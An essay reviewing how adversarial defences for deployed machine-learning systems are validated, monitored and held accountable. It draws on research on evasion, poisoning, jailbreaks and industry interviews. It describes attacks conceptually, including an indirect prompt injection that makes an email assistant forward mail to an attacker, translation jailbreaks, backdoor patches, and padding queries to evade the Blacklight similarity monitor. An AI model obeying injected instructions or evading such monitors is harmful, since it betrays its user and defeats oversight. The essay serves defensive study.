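# Validation, monitoring and accountability of adversarial defences in deployed machine-learning systems

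## What an adversarial defence is, and how deployment changes it

An adversarial defence is a measure meant to keep a machine-learning system working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. In machine learning, a computer derives rules from examples, and the result is called a model. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or harmless. Spammers, fraudsters and malware writers gain when a model makes mistakes, and so do chatbot users who want an answer the chatbot is meant to refuse. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could fool simple spam filters, and the field grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture.

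When a company puts a defence into a product, somebody has to find out whether it stops the attackers it will meet (validation), notice if it no longer does (monitoring), give reasons for having and relying on it (justification), and answer for it when it fails (accountability). A company can do any one of these and neglect the rest.

### Attacks on a model in use, and on a model in training

The oldest attack on a finished model is evasion, in which the attacker alters a harmful input until the model classifies it as harmless. A phisher who copies a bank's login page may blur the bank's logo so that the detector no longer recognises which company the page imitates. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, examined pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022, and picked out 100 that looked like deliberate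 evasion. Of these, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had a cropped one. They could not prove how the phishers had made the pages, but nothing in the pages required knowledge of machine learning.

Academic work on evasion mostly concerns adversarial examples, which are a narrower problem. Suppose a model M correctly labels an input x as y, so M(x) = y. The attacker looks for a change ε such that the correct label for x + ε is still y, but M(x + ε) ≠ y. An attacker with access to the model's internals can search for ε using the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would change the output.

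Language models brought two more attacks. One is the jailbreak, an input with which a user gets the model to produce content it is meant to refuse. Translating a forbidden request into a less common language sometimes works. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that this is because the model's general training covers the language but its refusal training may not.

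In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, turning the model against its user's intent. For example, an attacker could send a message to someone whose assistant summarises their email, and include an instruction to forward certain emails to the attacker's address. The assistant may follow it because it receives the user's instructions and the text of the email through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and reserve "direct" for attempts by the user. The difference matters for defence because a jailbreaker is the user, whereas the user of a hijacked email assistant is usually the victim.

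Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter, so that other malicious mail would get through later. They could try this because Google kept updating the filter on newly received mail. Other poisoning attacks leave a backdoor. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some pictures in a training set and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture with the patch. Such a classifier can do well on ordinary pictures, so a normal accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

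### The main kinds of defence

In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the model during training, labels them correctly and trains the model on them too. Stronger attacks in the training set produce a more robust model. This method makes training slower and more expensive, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Certified methods aim to prove robustness. In randomised smoothing, the best known of them, the defender feeds a classifier f many copies of an input x, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The resulting smoothed classifier g returns the class c that maximises the probability that f(x + noise) = c. If one class leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to x below a calculable size can alter the result. This guarantee typically covers only some inputs, and only changes that are small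 by a particular mathematical measure of distance. A phisher could make a larger change, for example by cropping a logo.

Filters inspect a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model, so an operator can add one without retraining the model. The filter for a language model is often a second language model, trained or instructed to flag harmful text. Attackers can fool the filter too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. It also blocks or flags some harmless inputs, and in a product these false positives affect paying customers.

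The remaining approach is to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model and to limit what the system may do. An email assistant that can draft messages but cannot send them is much less useful to an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues suggest splitting the work between several language models with different permissions, or letting a model access untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface. They suggest this because, as of March 2025, language models remained highly vulnerable to attacks by their own users despite the growing number of proposed defences.

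Cryptographers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. This makes it very important who checked a defence and how they did it.

### Against whom? The threat model

Evaluating a defence requires specifying the attacker it has to stop. A threat model does this by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

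The goal of the phisher with the blurred logo is to keep a fake login page online long enough to collect passwords. The phisher knows only that some detector exists and that it probably looks at logos. They can change anything on the page and publish as many pages as they like, but they cannot see the detector's score. Their strategy is to blur the logo, publish the page and wait to see whether it is added to a blocklist.

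The attacker in a typical research paper may have only that goal in common with the phisher. This attacker might know the training data, the model's features and the learning algorithm, and would use them to compute a gradient. Or the attacker might know none of this but be able to send the model thousands of queries and study the answers. A cap on the number of queries would badly hamper the second attacker but would not affect the phisher. So a claim that a defence "stops 95% of attacks" means almost nothing unless the threat model is stated.

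Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use the terms "white-box" (an attacker who knows everything) and "black-box" (one who knows nothing) inconsistently. In one paper the black-box attacker has no access even to substitute data, while in another the attacker can practise on ready-made models for the same task. They recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and of which component.

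### A model is one part of a system

That last phrase, "of which component", matters in deployment because a company releases a whole machine-learning system. The system is the product around the model, including its input handling, its rules, often several models, sometimes human reviewers, and some way of responding to what they find. Some inputs may never reach a model. Network intrusion detectors, for example, commonly compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks first and process any matches separately.

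Attackers can exploit the parts of a system around the model. Many image classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size, so the system shrinks each upload first. Researchers have made pictures that show one thing at full size and another after shrinking. The system then gives the upload the wrong label even though the model labels the shrunken picture correctly, so adversarial training on the model would not help.

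The parts of a system around the model can also make an attack much harder. The best public example is Facebook's anti-spam system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe it as a funnel of four layers: automation, access, activity and application.

### One spam post at Facebook

In the setting many research papers study, a spammer trying to post a pornographic picture with a link under it would face a single classifier that labels the post "allow" or "block". The spammer would see the label, alter a few pixels and try again until the post went through.

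At Facebook, the post first goes through the automation layer, which checks whether a script or bot is behind the action. This check rules out the approach in research papers of sending many queries in a short time. The spammer might, however, slow the script down enough to pass.

The access layer then checks whether the account legitimately obtained its permission to post. Most malicious activity on the site comes from fake or hijacked accounts. Suppose the spammer's account looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. The post moves on to the later layers, but the system may now allow the account fewer actions in a given time.

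The activity layer is based on behaviour, such as how fast the account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other people on the network. Very few people who see a link to counterfeit sunglasses will buy a pair, so a single post earns next to nothing and the spammer has to post in bulk, which ordinary users do not do. A patient spammer who posted rarely and imitated a normal user could get past this layer. Apruzzese and colleagues think this is acceptable because few spammers will put in so much effort for so little return. That seems right for people selling sunglasses, but it is less reassuring for attackers with a political motive, who may not need each post to make money.

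Only the application layer uses a model to examine the picture for nudity. Most researchers would attack this classifier, but Facebook treats it as the last line of defence. It is meant to catch whatever gets past the other three layers, as well as ordinary users who break the rules on a small scale.

When a layer classifies a post as malicious, a separate response stage selects an action. It may ban the account, remove the post, require the user to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), or monitor without intervening yet.

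The spammer sees very little of this. If the post disappears, the cause could be the script, the account, the pace of posting or the picture, and the spammer usually can't tell which. Altering the picture won't help if the account was the cause. The same post may even draw different responses at different times, for reasons outside the spammer's control, and if the system delays acting, the spammer has no response to learn from.

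The published description of the funnel gives no catch rates for any layer, so readers cannot judge how well it works. It also comes from people with inside knowledge, whose claims outsiders cannot easily check. The opacity that hinders spammers would also hinder an independent tester, who could not tell whether the nudity classifier had stopped a test post or had never seen it. Having many parts does not by itself make a system secure. The phishing detector that struggled with blurred logos was a commercial product made of several models, with human analysts behind them.

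### What a team with full access found

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they developed against deployed systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research and, unlike outsiders, they could see every component. They do not name the product.

The weak points they found were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. In one pattern, a first model failed to reject an invalid input, so a second model had to process data outside its proper range. The second model then behaved unpredictably, which gave an attacker useful information about the system or, at worst, control of it. Making each model more accurate does not repair such a flaw, because the flaw is in how the models are connected.

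Attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when the attackers knew the models' architecture, parameters and configuration. Operators could therefore defend a system without changing any model, by making it stop answering after several wrong inputs, much as a bank card locks after several wrong PINs.

Software companies normally fix a security hole by sending out an update. Evtimov and colleagues' third lesson was that this is harder with models, because other code relied on their outputs following a familiar pattern. Where a product stored those outputs, engineers had to run the old model beside the new one until enough new data had accumulated. As a result, known holes could stay open for a long time. The team had more success leaving the model unchanged and adding defences around it, which engineers could patch quickly.

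All this is testimony from a single team. It includes no counts of attacks or flaws, and it dates from before chatbots became mass products. Guards around the model are the easiest part to change, but the same team found that the existing checks for keeping out invalid inputs were more improvised and less robust than the models they protected. Because engineers can patch a guard in a day, within months the guard in use may be very different from the one they tested.

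### Four questions about one filter

Suppose a company runs the email assistant described earlier, with a filter in front of it that looks for hidden instructions.

Validation tests whether the filter does what its makers claim against the attackers it will meet. Before release, the company might pay a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The team might send 200 booby-trapped emails, and the company would count how many get through, as well as how many harmless emails the filter blocks. Some of the team should know how the filter works and design their emails to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack.

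Monitoring requires someone to watch the released system, check whether anyone is attacking the filter and whether it still protects against attacks, and act on what they find. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks or a more capable model can make the result out of date.

Justifying the filter means showing that the company needs it and that it works well enough for the company to run the assistant. The company may not need a filter if the assistant can't send mail or open links. But a filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 may still be too weak for an assistant that can make payments.

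Accountability means that someone has to explain the filter and its failures to a person who can impose consequences, since without them the explanation would be optional.

Now suppose the red team gets only two emails through in January, and the company releases the assistant and moves its engineers to other work. The company has validated its filter but does not monitor it, so nobody is reading the logs in March when an attacker finds a new phrasing that the filter misses.

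A second company buys the same filter and does monitor it. In April its security staff see the assistant forwarding mail to strange addresses and report it. The product team replies that the filter came from a supplier, and the supplier replies that it never promised to stop every attack, so nobody is accountable for the filter even though it is monitored.

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) deserve credit for asking early on who should implement adversarial defences, validate them and justify the need for them, when most of the literature was about the defences themselves. Their short discussion paper, *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, presents no new data. They observe that data scientists have well-defined jobs training and testing models, but that a deployed model also needs monitoring and inspection, and its security may fall to cybersecurity staff. They propose dividing the work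 among several professions. This leaves open who is accountable for it, since an engineer can maintain a filter every day without owing an explanation to anyone harmed when it fails.

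## Why research rewards new attacks and new defences

Most papers in adversarial machine learning present a new way to break a model or a new way to protect one. Critics complain that researchers publish too many attacks and too few defences. They also complain that work on both leaves little effort for testing a defence in a real product, monitoring it after release, or asking whether anyone needed it. These complaints often appear together, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, since a field could publish attacks and defences in equal numbers and never check whether the defences worked.

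### Counting attacks and defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) examined the works cited in 16 systematisation papers, which are long reviews that organise the existing work on a topic. Zhang labelled each cited work an attack, a defence or "other" according to its main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence.

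The imbalance between attacks and defences is mild and depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. If each paper counts once for every review that cites it, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio falls to 1.1 without the review of black-box attacks and rises to 1.9 without the review of certified robustness. Reviews of attacks naturally cite attacks, so the totals partly reflect which topics people have chosen to review.

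The labels "attack" and "defence" are also debatable. Zhang counts tools against facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone who wears one to keep strangers from identifying them would probably call it a defence.

Zhang also counted the papers in surveys on other subjects, such as deepfakes and model theft. The average ratio for 15 of these surveys was 2.15 attacks per defence, well above the earlier figure of 1.24. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because a survey with five attacks per defence raises the average far more than one with five defences per attack lowers it. The average also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data), although Zhang's table lists 14 attacks and 68 defences for it. The 16 surveys with both counts have a total of 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, or 1.45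 attacks per defence.

Two of these surveys date from 2026 and cover almost the same subject, jailbreaks of language models. One cites 25 attacks and 31 defences, and the other cites 41 attacks and 8 defences. Such a large difference between surveys of one small field makes it hard to put much weight on a citation count.

In Zhang's count, the ratio of attacks to defences was higher at security venues than at AI venues. Security venues published 189 attacks and 90 defences, a ratio of 2.10, while AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defences, a ratio of 1.12. All four leading security conferences published more attacks than defences, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.5 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, published more defences than attacks, with ratios of 0.82 and 0.84. Computer vision was the exception on the AI side, with 4.64 attacks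 for each defence at CVPR, its best-known conference.

All of these are citations, so they reflect what reviewers chose to mention as well as what researchers produced. For the security conferences, though, two counts of the proceedings are consistent with Zhang's findings. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them at the same four conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 72% were about attacks. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, looked only at papers on evasion at two of the four conferences in 2023, and counted 21 attacks and 4 defences.

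Attacks outnumber defences by at least two to one at security conferences, but probably not in machine-learning research generally. The gap Zhang reports opens around 2016, is widest in 2021 and narrows after 2022. Zhang warns against reading the narrowing as a recovery, because reviews take years to catch up with new work.

### What researchers test, and where

Zhang's figures have little bearing on whether researchers neglect evaluation. Benchmarks, which compare methods on a common test, went into the "other" category, which Zhang left out of the analysis. A paper comparing ten filters on the same jailbreaks would therefore not be counted. Trying to break a defence is one of the main ways to find out whether it works, but a paper that breaks a published defence would count as an attack. The attack figures may therefore already include some of the evaluation that critics want more of.

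The review of 88 papers comes closer, although it is several years old and predates most work on chatbots. Only 20% of the papers experimented on a real machine-learning system, and 80% used standard research datasets. Most (63%) studied images. Just 5% studied malware, phishing or network intrusion, the areas where people already make money by fooling detectors.

To decide whether a defence is worth having, a company needs some idea of what an attack would cost the attacker, what damage it would do and what the defence would cost to run. In the same review, Apruzzese and colleagues found that 27% of the papers never mentioned economics. A little over half tried to measure some kind of cost, but often ignored the time and expertise of the people involved. Defence papers gave more attention to cost than attack papers did, usually by reporting how much the defence slowed the model down or reduced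 its accuracy.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found similar habits among researchers who use machine learning to build security tools. They picked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the same four conferences, on topics such as malware detection and online scams. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped to settle disagreements. More than half of the papers showed at least some "lab-only evaluation", which means testing a system only in the laboratory without discussing its practical limits. More than half also had an inadequate threat model, usually because the researchers had not considered that someone might attack the learning component itself.

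They then wrote to the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation was frequent in security research, more than for any of the other nine mistakes. Those who replied may be more self-critical than those who didn't, and the 30 papers were not a random sample. The papers covered detectors in general, and few if any were about adversarial defences. Still, researchers building tools to catch criminals failed strikingly often to consider how the criminals would respond.

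Arp and colleagues showed how a laboratory test can hide a detector's weakness. They trained DREBIN, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and it found 96% of the malware. When they repeated the test with apps that all came from Google Play, it found only 85%, even though nobody was trying to fool it. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps in the test were harmless, and a reader who saw only that number would have missed the problem.

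These studies give good reason to think that realistic testing was rare, but they don't establish that new attacks and defences crowded it out. That would require evidence that researchers would otherwise have spent their time on evaluation. There are other possible explanations. For example, many researchers have no access to a working spam filter or its logs, and would still have none if they stopped publishing attacks.

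### Rules that leave monitoring out

The assumptions that researchers share provide a better argument for crowding out. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the usual threat model for evasion lets the attacker send the model unlimited queries, while the defender chooses a defence once and cannot react afterwards. Under these assumptions, a defender gets no credit for noticing an attack and blocking the account. Eykholt and colleagues checked the 31 evasion defences in a well-known IBM software library, and every one either made the model itself more robust or tried to filter out adversarial inputs.

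To see what the rules leave out, Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small image classifier with two standard methods, one using the model's gradient and the other using only its answers. Both attacks always succeeded, but they needed several queries, each very similar to the one before. The researchers then added Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when a query is too similar to a recent one, and gave it a memory of 50 queries. When the classifier had been adversarially trained, Blacklight caught the gradient attack in 93 of 100 trials and the other attack in 87.

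The detector produced no false alarms on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, even though such a set might contain many similar pictures. However, an attacker can send harmless queries between the adversarial ones. When enough of these pushed the earlier attempts out of the detector's memory, the attack nearly always succeeded. The attacker still has to pay for the extra queries and guess how long the memory is, and a wrong guess raises the alarm.

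The Blacklight experiment is itself a laboratory test on small images, with a single attacker who made no effort to hide in the main trials, so it isn't good evidence that Blacklight would protect a real product. But the usual rules would give a defender no reason to try anything like Blacklight, and a researcher who wants to publish a defence does better to work on the model.

### Novelty

Zhang offers six explanations for why attacks get ahead, and supports them mainly with remarks from the 16 reviews. The explanations are plausible, but Zhang does not measure how much each one matters. They also have to be consistent with defences being slightly ahead at NeurIPS and ICML.

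Novelty is the simplest reason. An attack can be new because the technique is new or because nobody has tried it on a particular target before, and every new language model is a new target. One review in Zhang's sample covers membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The review describes a surge of such attacks on language models after the GPT models appeared, and reports that many of the papers had weak or flawed tests. It cites 43 attacks and 8 defences.

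A new defence can also take little effort, however. Researchers can put a known filter in front of a new model and report the result. Machine-learning conferences presumably like novelty as much as security conferences do, and they publish plenty of defences. A careful re-examination of last year's filter would be neither a new attack nor a new defence. The demand for novelty seems to me to explain the lower reward for such work better than it explains the preference for attacks over defences.

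### One success against every possible attack

A researcher proposing an attack has to find only one input that works, while a researcher proposing a defence has to rule all of them out. In the notation used for adversarial examples, the attack works if M(x + ε) ≠ y for some input x and some permitted change ε. The defence works only if M(x + ε) = y for every x and every permitted ε, so a single counterexample refutes it.

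Researchers also add to this difference by assuming attackers can do more than is realistic. Eykholt and colleagues criticise a USENIX Security 2023 paper about a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. In the attack, a doctor or nurse hides unauthorised access to one record by also opening a carefully chosen set of others. The attacker can see inside the detection model, which a nurse normally can't. Even in the version where the attacker knows only part of the access log, that part contains about 24,700 entries a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Anyone with this much access would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the detector.

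Zhang gives a similar case from federated learning, where many devices train a model together by sending updates instead of their data. Some attacks reconstruct the data from these updates, and they work best when each update comes from a single example. This suits the attacker, but a defence must work under much more varied conditions.

Reviewers should not demand less of defences, because an attacker needs only one hole and people who rely on a defence deserve to know about it. Eykholt and colleagues want "every possible attack" to mean only those attacks that a realistic attacker could carry out on the whole system. This seems right for the hospital, but it is harder to apply to a new product, where nobody yet knows what realistic attackers will do.

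### Getting a defence past reviewers

Attacks are also easier to write up. Researchers who break a trusted system can give reviewers an example to check, while those who propose a defence can only report that nothing they tried has broken it. According to Eykholt and colleagues, reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that the tests were insufficient, and ask for more than the researchers can do in the short time allowed. They add that a defence may be accepted if it is too complicated for a reviewer to find the flaw. That would be bad for companies, which need defences their own engineers can understand.

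Their direct evidence is two rejections from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2020. In one, a reviewer called the defence a clever version of gradient masking, which hides the gradient from an attacker without making the model more robust. In the other, a reviewer asked for tests with adaptive attacks. The authors replied that they had already run some, asked how to make them stronger, and got no answer.

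Two rejections can't establish a bias, and Eykholt and colleagues do not claim that either defence worked. In Zhang's data, ICLR has slightly more defences than attacks. Neither Zhang nor Eykholt and colleagues report acceptance rates, which would settle the matter. If researchers submit three attacks to a security conference for every defence, fair reviewers will accept them in about the same ratio. Reviewers also have good reason to be suspicious of defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many published defences did little more than obscure the gradient, and that attackers could easily get round them.

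### Defences that wear out

Zhang suggests that attacks keep their prestige longer than defences do. Researchers treat a new weakness as a discovery about how models behave and remember it even after the exploit stops working, but they treat a defence as a temporary repair. For example, certified robustness guarantees that hold for small models often don't carry over to larger ones, so researchers have to start again.

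This is the least well supported of the six explanations, because Zhang gives no measure of prestige. Adversarial training is also a counterexample. Eykholt and colleagues note that it is still the simplest way to get a measurable improvement in robustness, so at least one defence has outlasted most of the attacks on it. If defences do quickly stop working, somebody should monitor them after release, but researchers normally finish a conference paper long before that work could begin.

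### Cost, and what companies keep to themselves

Attacking a system often takes few resources. University researchers can use ordinary laboratory equipment to recover a neural network from physical signals that leak from the chip it runs on. Preventing this may require a redesigned chip, which a university can't manufacture and maintain.

Some defences are inexpensive. Devices in federated learning can stop some data-reconstruction attacks by sending coarser or less complete updates, although engineers have to tune this carefully to avoid damaging the model. Building a prototype defence for a small image classifier costs about as little as building an attack on one. Cost therefore seems a better explanation for the lack of work on monitoring, which requires a live product, its logs and staff who stay with it for months.

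Companies have all of these, but they publish little about their defences. A review of how attackers extract models from phones and other devices says its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat. Zhang rightly observes that such defences may still exist. A company gains little by describing its defences and might help attackers by doing so, whereas an outsider who breaks them can publish a paper about it.

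If companies have many unpublished defences, defenders are doing better against attacks than the literature suggests. Outsiders cannot tell how much better, and interviews with practitioners suggest that some companies have no defences at all. Secrecy also keeps others from learning what a company has found. If one company discovers that a filter fails after three months, its competitors may have to discover it for themselves.

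### Do the published defences run?

A company that wants to use published defences first has to get them working. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tried this with 35 tools from the previous 12 years of research. These included defences against evasion and poisoning, as well as tools for privacy, fairness, explaining a model's decisions and proving who owns a model.

Eleven of the 35 tools had no public code. The team excluded another four because they were for tables of data and the experiments used images. Of the remaining 20, six would not run because of bugs the team could not fix, and 14 worked, some only after small repairs such as replacing outdated software packages. Excluding the four for tables, 14 of 31 tools worked. The team normally accepted a tool if it came within 3% of its published result, so the experiments tested whether the tools performed as reported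 in the laboratory, not whether they would stop a real attacker.

A product also usually needs more than one defence, and defences can conflict. Sharma and colleagues compared their results with earlier work on 15 pairings of different kinds of tool and found a conflict in eight, meaning that at least one measure of performance got worse by more than a set amount. Adversarial training during the main training run conflicted with all five tools paired with it. One of these was watermarking, in which the owner trains a model to give planted answers to secret inputs so that they can recognise a stolen copy. Adversarial training tends to suppress the planted answers.

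Whether two defences conflict can depend on when each is applied. Adversarial training conflicted with a tool that removes backdoors after training, but when researchers instead removed suspicious examples from the data before training, both protections improved. Engineers could not learn this from papers that test each defence alone. Such conflicts are also difficult to predict. An earlier method for forecasting which defences would combine well wrongly predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would not conflict.

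All these results come from one dataset of small images and one small neural network. The team kept each tool's original training settings, which may explain some of the conflicts. They also did not examine why code was missing or broken. Academic incentives are an obvious possible cause, since researchers get credit when a paper appears and little for keeping its code running five years later. Other possible causes are that students graduate and software libraries change.

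### Should researchers publish fewer attacks?

Zhang wants more reward for defence research, but also considers the view that the present balance is right because nobody can defend a system before knowing how it fails. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people feared, as a review of data reconstruction in federated learning did for some earlier claims. Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples and membership inference for years, and that the gap between attack and defence research grew as the field matured, when it should have shrunk. This reply is persuasive for small changes to pictures, but less so for assistants that read email and take actions, since each new ability gives attackers something new to try.

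Another view is that enough defences exist on paper, but too few people turn them into something a company can use. The experience of Sharma and colleagues supports this, since working code for the 11 of 35 tools that had none would have helped them more than another tool. Zhang accepts much of this view and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang adds that private engineering alone would leave the public with no common knowledge of what works, and does not say which changes to funding, reviewing or hiring would achieve any of this.

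Attacks on published defences are arguably also a form of validation, and perhaps the least biased one, because the attacker has no stake in the defence succeeding. Outside testers attacked AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers published in 2023, and found flaws that its authors had missed. The testers and authors then worked together, and the authors improved the defence. If conferences had stopped accepting attack papers, the flaws might have remained.

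But attackers choose their own targets, and they are likely to pick well-known defences with public code. That excludes 11 of the 35 tools above and nearly everything that companies keep private. Breaking a defence once in a laboratory also doesn't show how much effort a criminal would need to break it in a product, or whether the company would notice. Only the company running the product can easily find that out, and it can do so without a conference's approval.

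## Why companies rarely test or watch their defences

People who build machine-learning systems seldom seem to test them by attacking them, though their companies can do so at any time. The most detailed evidence on why comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Only one of the 21 had tested a model for weaknesses to deliberate attack, only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored a released model for attacks. Nearly half did not know what adversarial machine learning was.

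Mink and colleagues recruited their interviewees through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. Applicants needed at least a year's experience building predictive models in a company, or gathering data for them. The advertisement did not mention security, since that would have attracted people who already cared about it. The interviewers asked about training and current projects before security, to see whether anyone would raise security unprompted. They stopped when further interviews produced no new themes.

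This is a sensible way to find out what keeps companies from defending their models, but it can't show how common each obstacle is, and Mink and colleagues don't claim it does. People who take freelance work may also know less than permanent staff about who handles security at a company.

### Nobody asks for protection

People publish far more new material on machine learning than anyone can read, so the interviewees mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required. Attacks on models almost never came up in these. Only one interviewee, who worked on military intelligence, recalled a task that took such attacks into account. The clients often didn't ask the team to consider attacks, and the team had to persuade its data suppliers that the threat was real.

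Compliance courses taught people to choose safe passwords and recognise phishing emails. One interviewee had obtained security certificates only to impress big clients. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered attacks on models, so a client could not have demanded one.

University courses had helped a little more. Three interviewees had come across the subject in a course, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard of it by chance, for example in a podcast about fake reviews. Anyone who wanted to know more had to read research papers, which several found hard to follow and even harder to apply. This is unsurprising, because academics gain little from making a defence usable. Interviewees normally took difficult questions to a colleague, but only the one in military intelligence had colleagues who specialised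 in machine-learning security.

### Tests that look for accidents

A team that knows nothing about attacks may not notice that its tests don't cover them. The interviewees tested their models all the time, but mostly for accuracy. One told colleagues to give the model any input they liked and promised a treat to anyone who broke it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or unusual formats. Such tests find mistakes that ordinary users might stumble on, but are much less likely to find an input that an attacker has spent hours refining.

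After release, some teams tracked accuracy or compared the latest data with last month's. These checks might reveal a crude poisoning attack, though only after it had done some damage. They would probably miss an evasion attack, because a few wrong answers hardly change an average. Some teams relied on clients to report errors, and several did not monitor their models at all.

Two interviewees who felt safe had misjudged their risk. One believed that an attacker would need to break into the company's own systems to create adversarial examples, but outsiders could query the company's models over the internet, and queries alone are often enough. The other worked in banking and relied on the security team as a first line of defence. However, the bank's clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, and a dishonest client might be able to recover some of that data from the answers.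 Mink and colleagues did not attack either system, so these weaknesses are likely but unproven.

### A defence without an owner

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping doctored pictures into its training set. Data engineers collect the pictures, data scientists train the model on them, and the error appears only when the model is running in a product. To prevent this, someone has to know what happens at all three stages.

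The interviewees rarely tested or watched their defences. One data scientist wasn't sure whether the engineers did anything to secure the data, and one engineer knew little about the models that others would build with the data. Several treated data from their own company or a client as safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

Security departments could fill the gap, but several interviewees had no contact with theirs. The interviewee in banking said their team and the security team had never worked on a project together. A security team that guards servers and accounts has little reason to examine a normal-looking query from a paying client. The data scientists who could recognise a suspicious query assume that the security team is handling the problem.

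When asked who should protect the model, interviewees named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Most of these probably did not know they were considered responsible. A few interviewees acted on their own initiative, including one who removed private information from a dataset, but such protection may disappear when that person changes jobs.

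Without someone responsible for the problem, nobody asks for time or money to deal with it. Interviewees described deadlines too short to develop defences, or even to read about them. The interviewee in military intelligence thought a proper effort would need three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one interviewee said a bank would not accept this because errors lose it money. Whether that refusal makes economic sense depends on the likely losses from an attack, which hardly any of these teams had tried to estimate.

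Each of these obstacles leads to the next. Clients do not ask for protection because they have not heard of the attacks. Staff therefore get no training, managers make nobody responsible, nobody requests a budget, and the company releases a model that it has tested only for accuracy. Nobody then looks for attacks or finds any, so the next client has no new reason to ask for protection. Interviewees described most of these steps, but Mink and colleagues did not follow any one company through all of them and can't say which step would be the most useful to change.

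### Organisations with more to fear

Upwork may have been the wrong place to look for well-defended companies. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, had earlier interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government. The team interviewed both the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, so they were less likely to miss work that one department did without telling the other.

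Only three of the 28 organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, and 22 said they did not. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction says that 25 organisations lacked the right tools, a figure that may include these three. Five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about phishing and malware and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

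Some of these organisations expected a supplier to protect them. Many security analysts assumed that widely used machine-learning software from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attackers. Ten organisations used models run by a cloud provider, and one respondent said they expected the provider to make these robust. In such an organisation, nobody may be responsible for a defence, even if its own teams communicate regularly.

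Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. Some people may have ignored research on adversarial examples because they didn't think they had that problem.

### Was the neglect reasonable?

The systems built by the people Mink and colleagues interviewed include sales forecasts, a tool for estimating property values, a classifier of oil and gas reserves and a model for planning postal deliveries. None is listed as a spam filter, malware detector or fraud detector. Probably few people would gain much from fooling most of these systems, and a team that spent six months protecting a sales forecast from adversarial examples would probably be wasting its time. The interviewee with the most obvious potential attackers also had expert colleagues and was required to consider attacks. Similarly, Facebook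 faces spammers and has built a layered defence against them.

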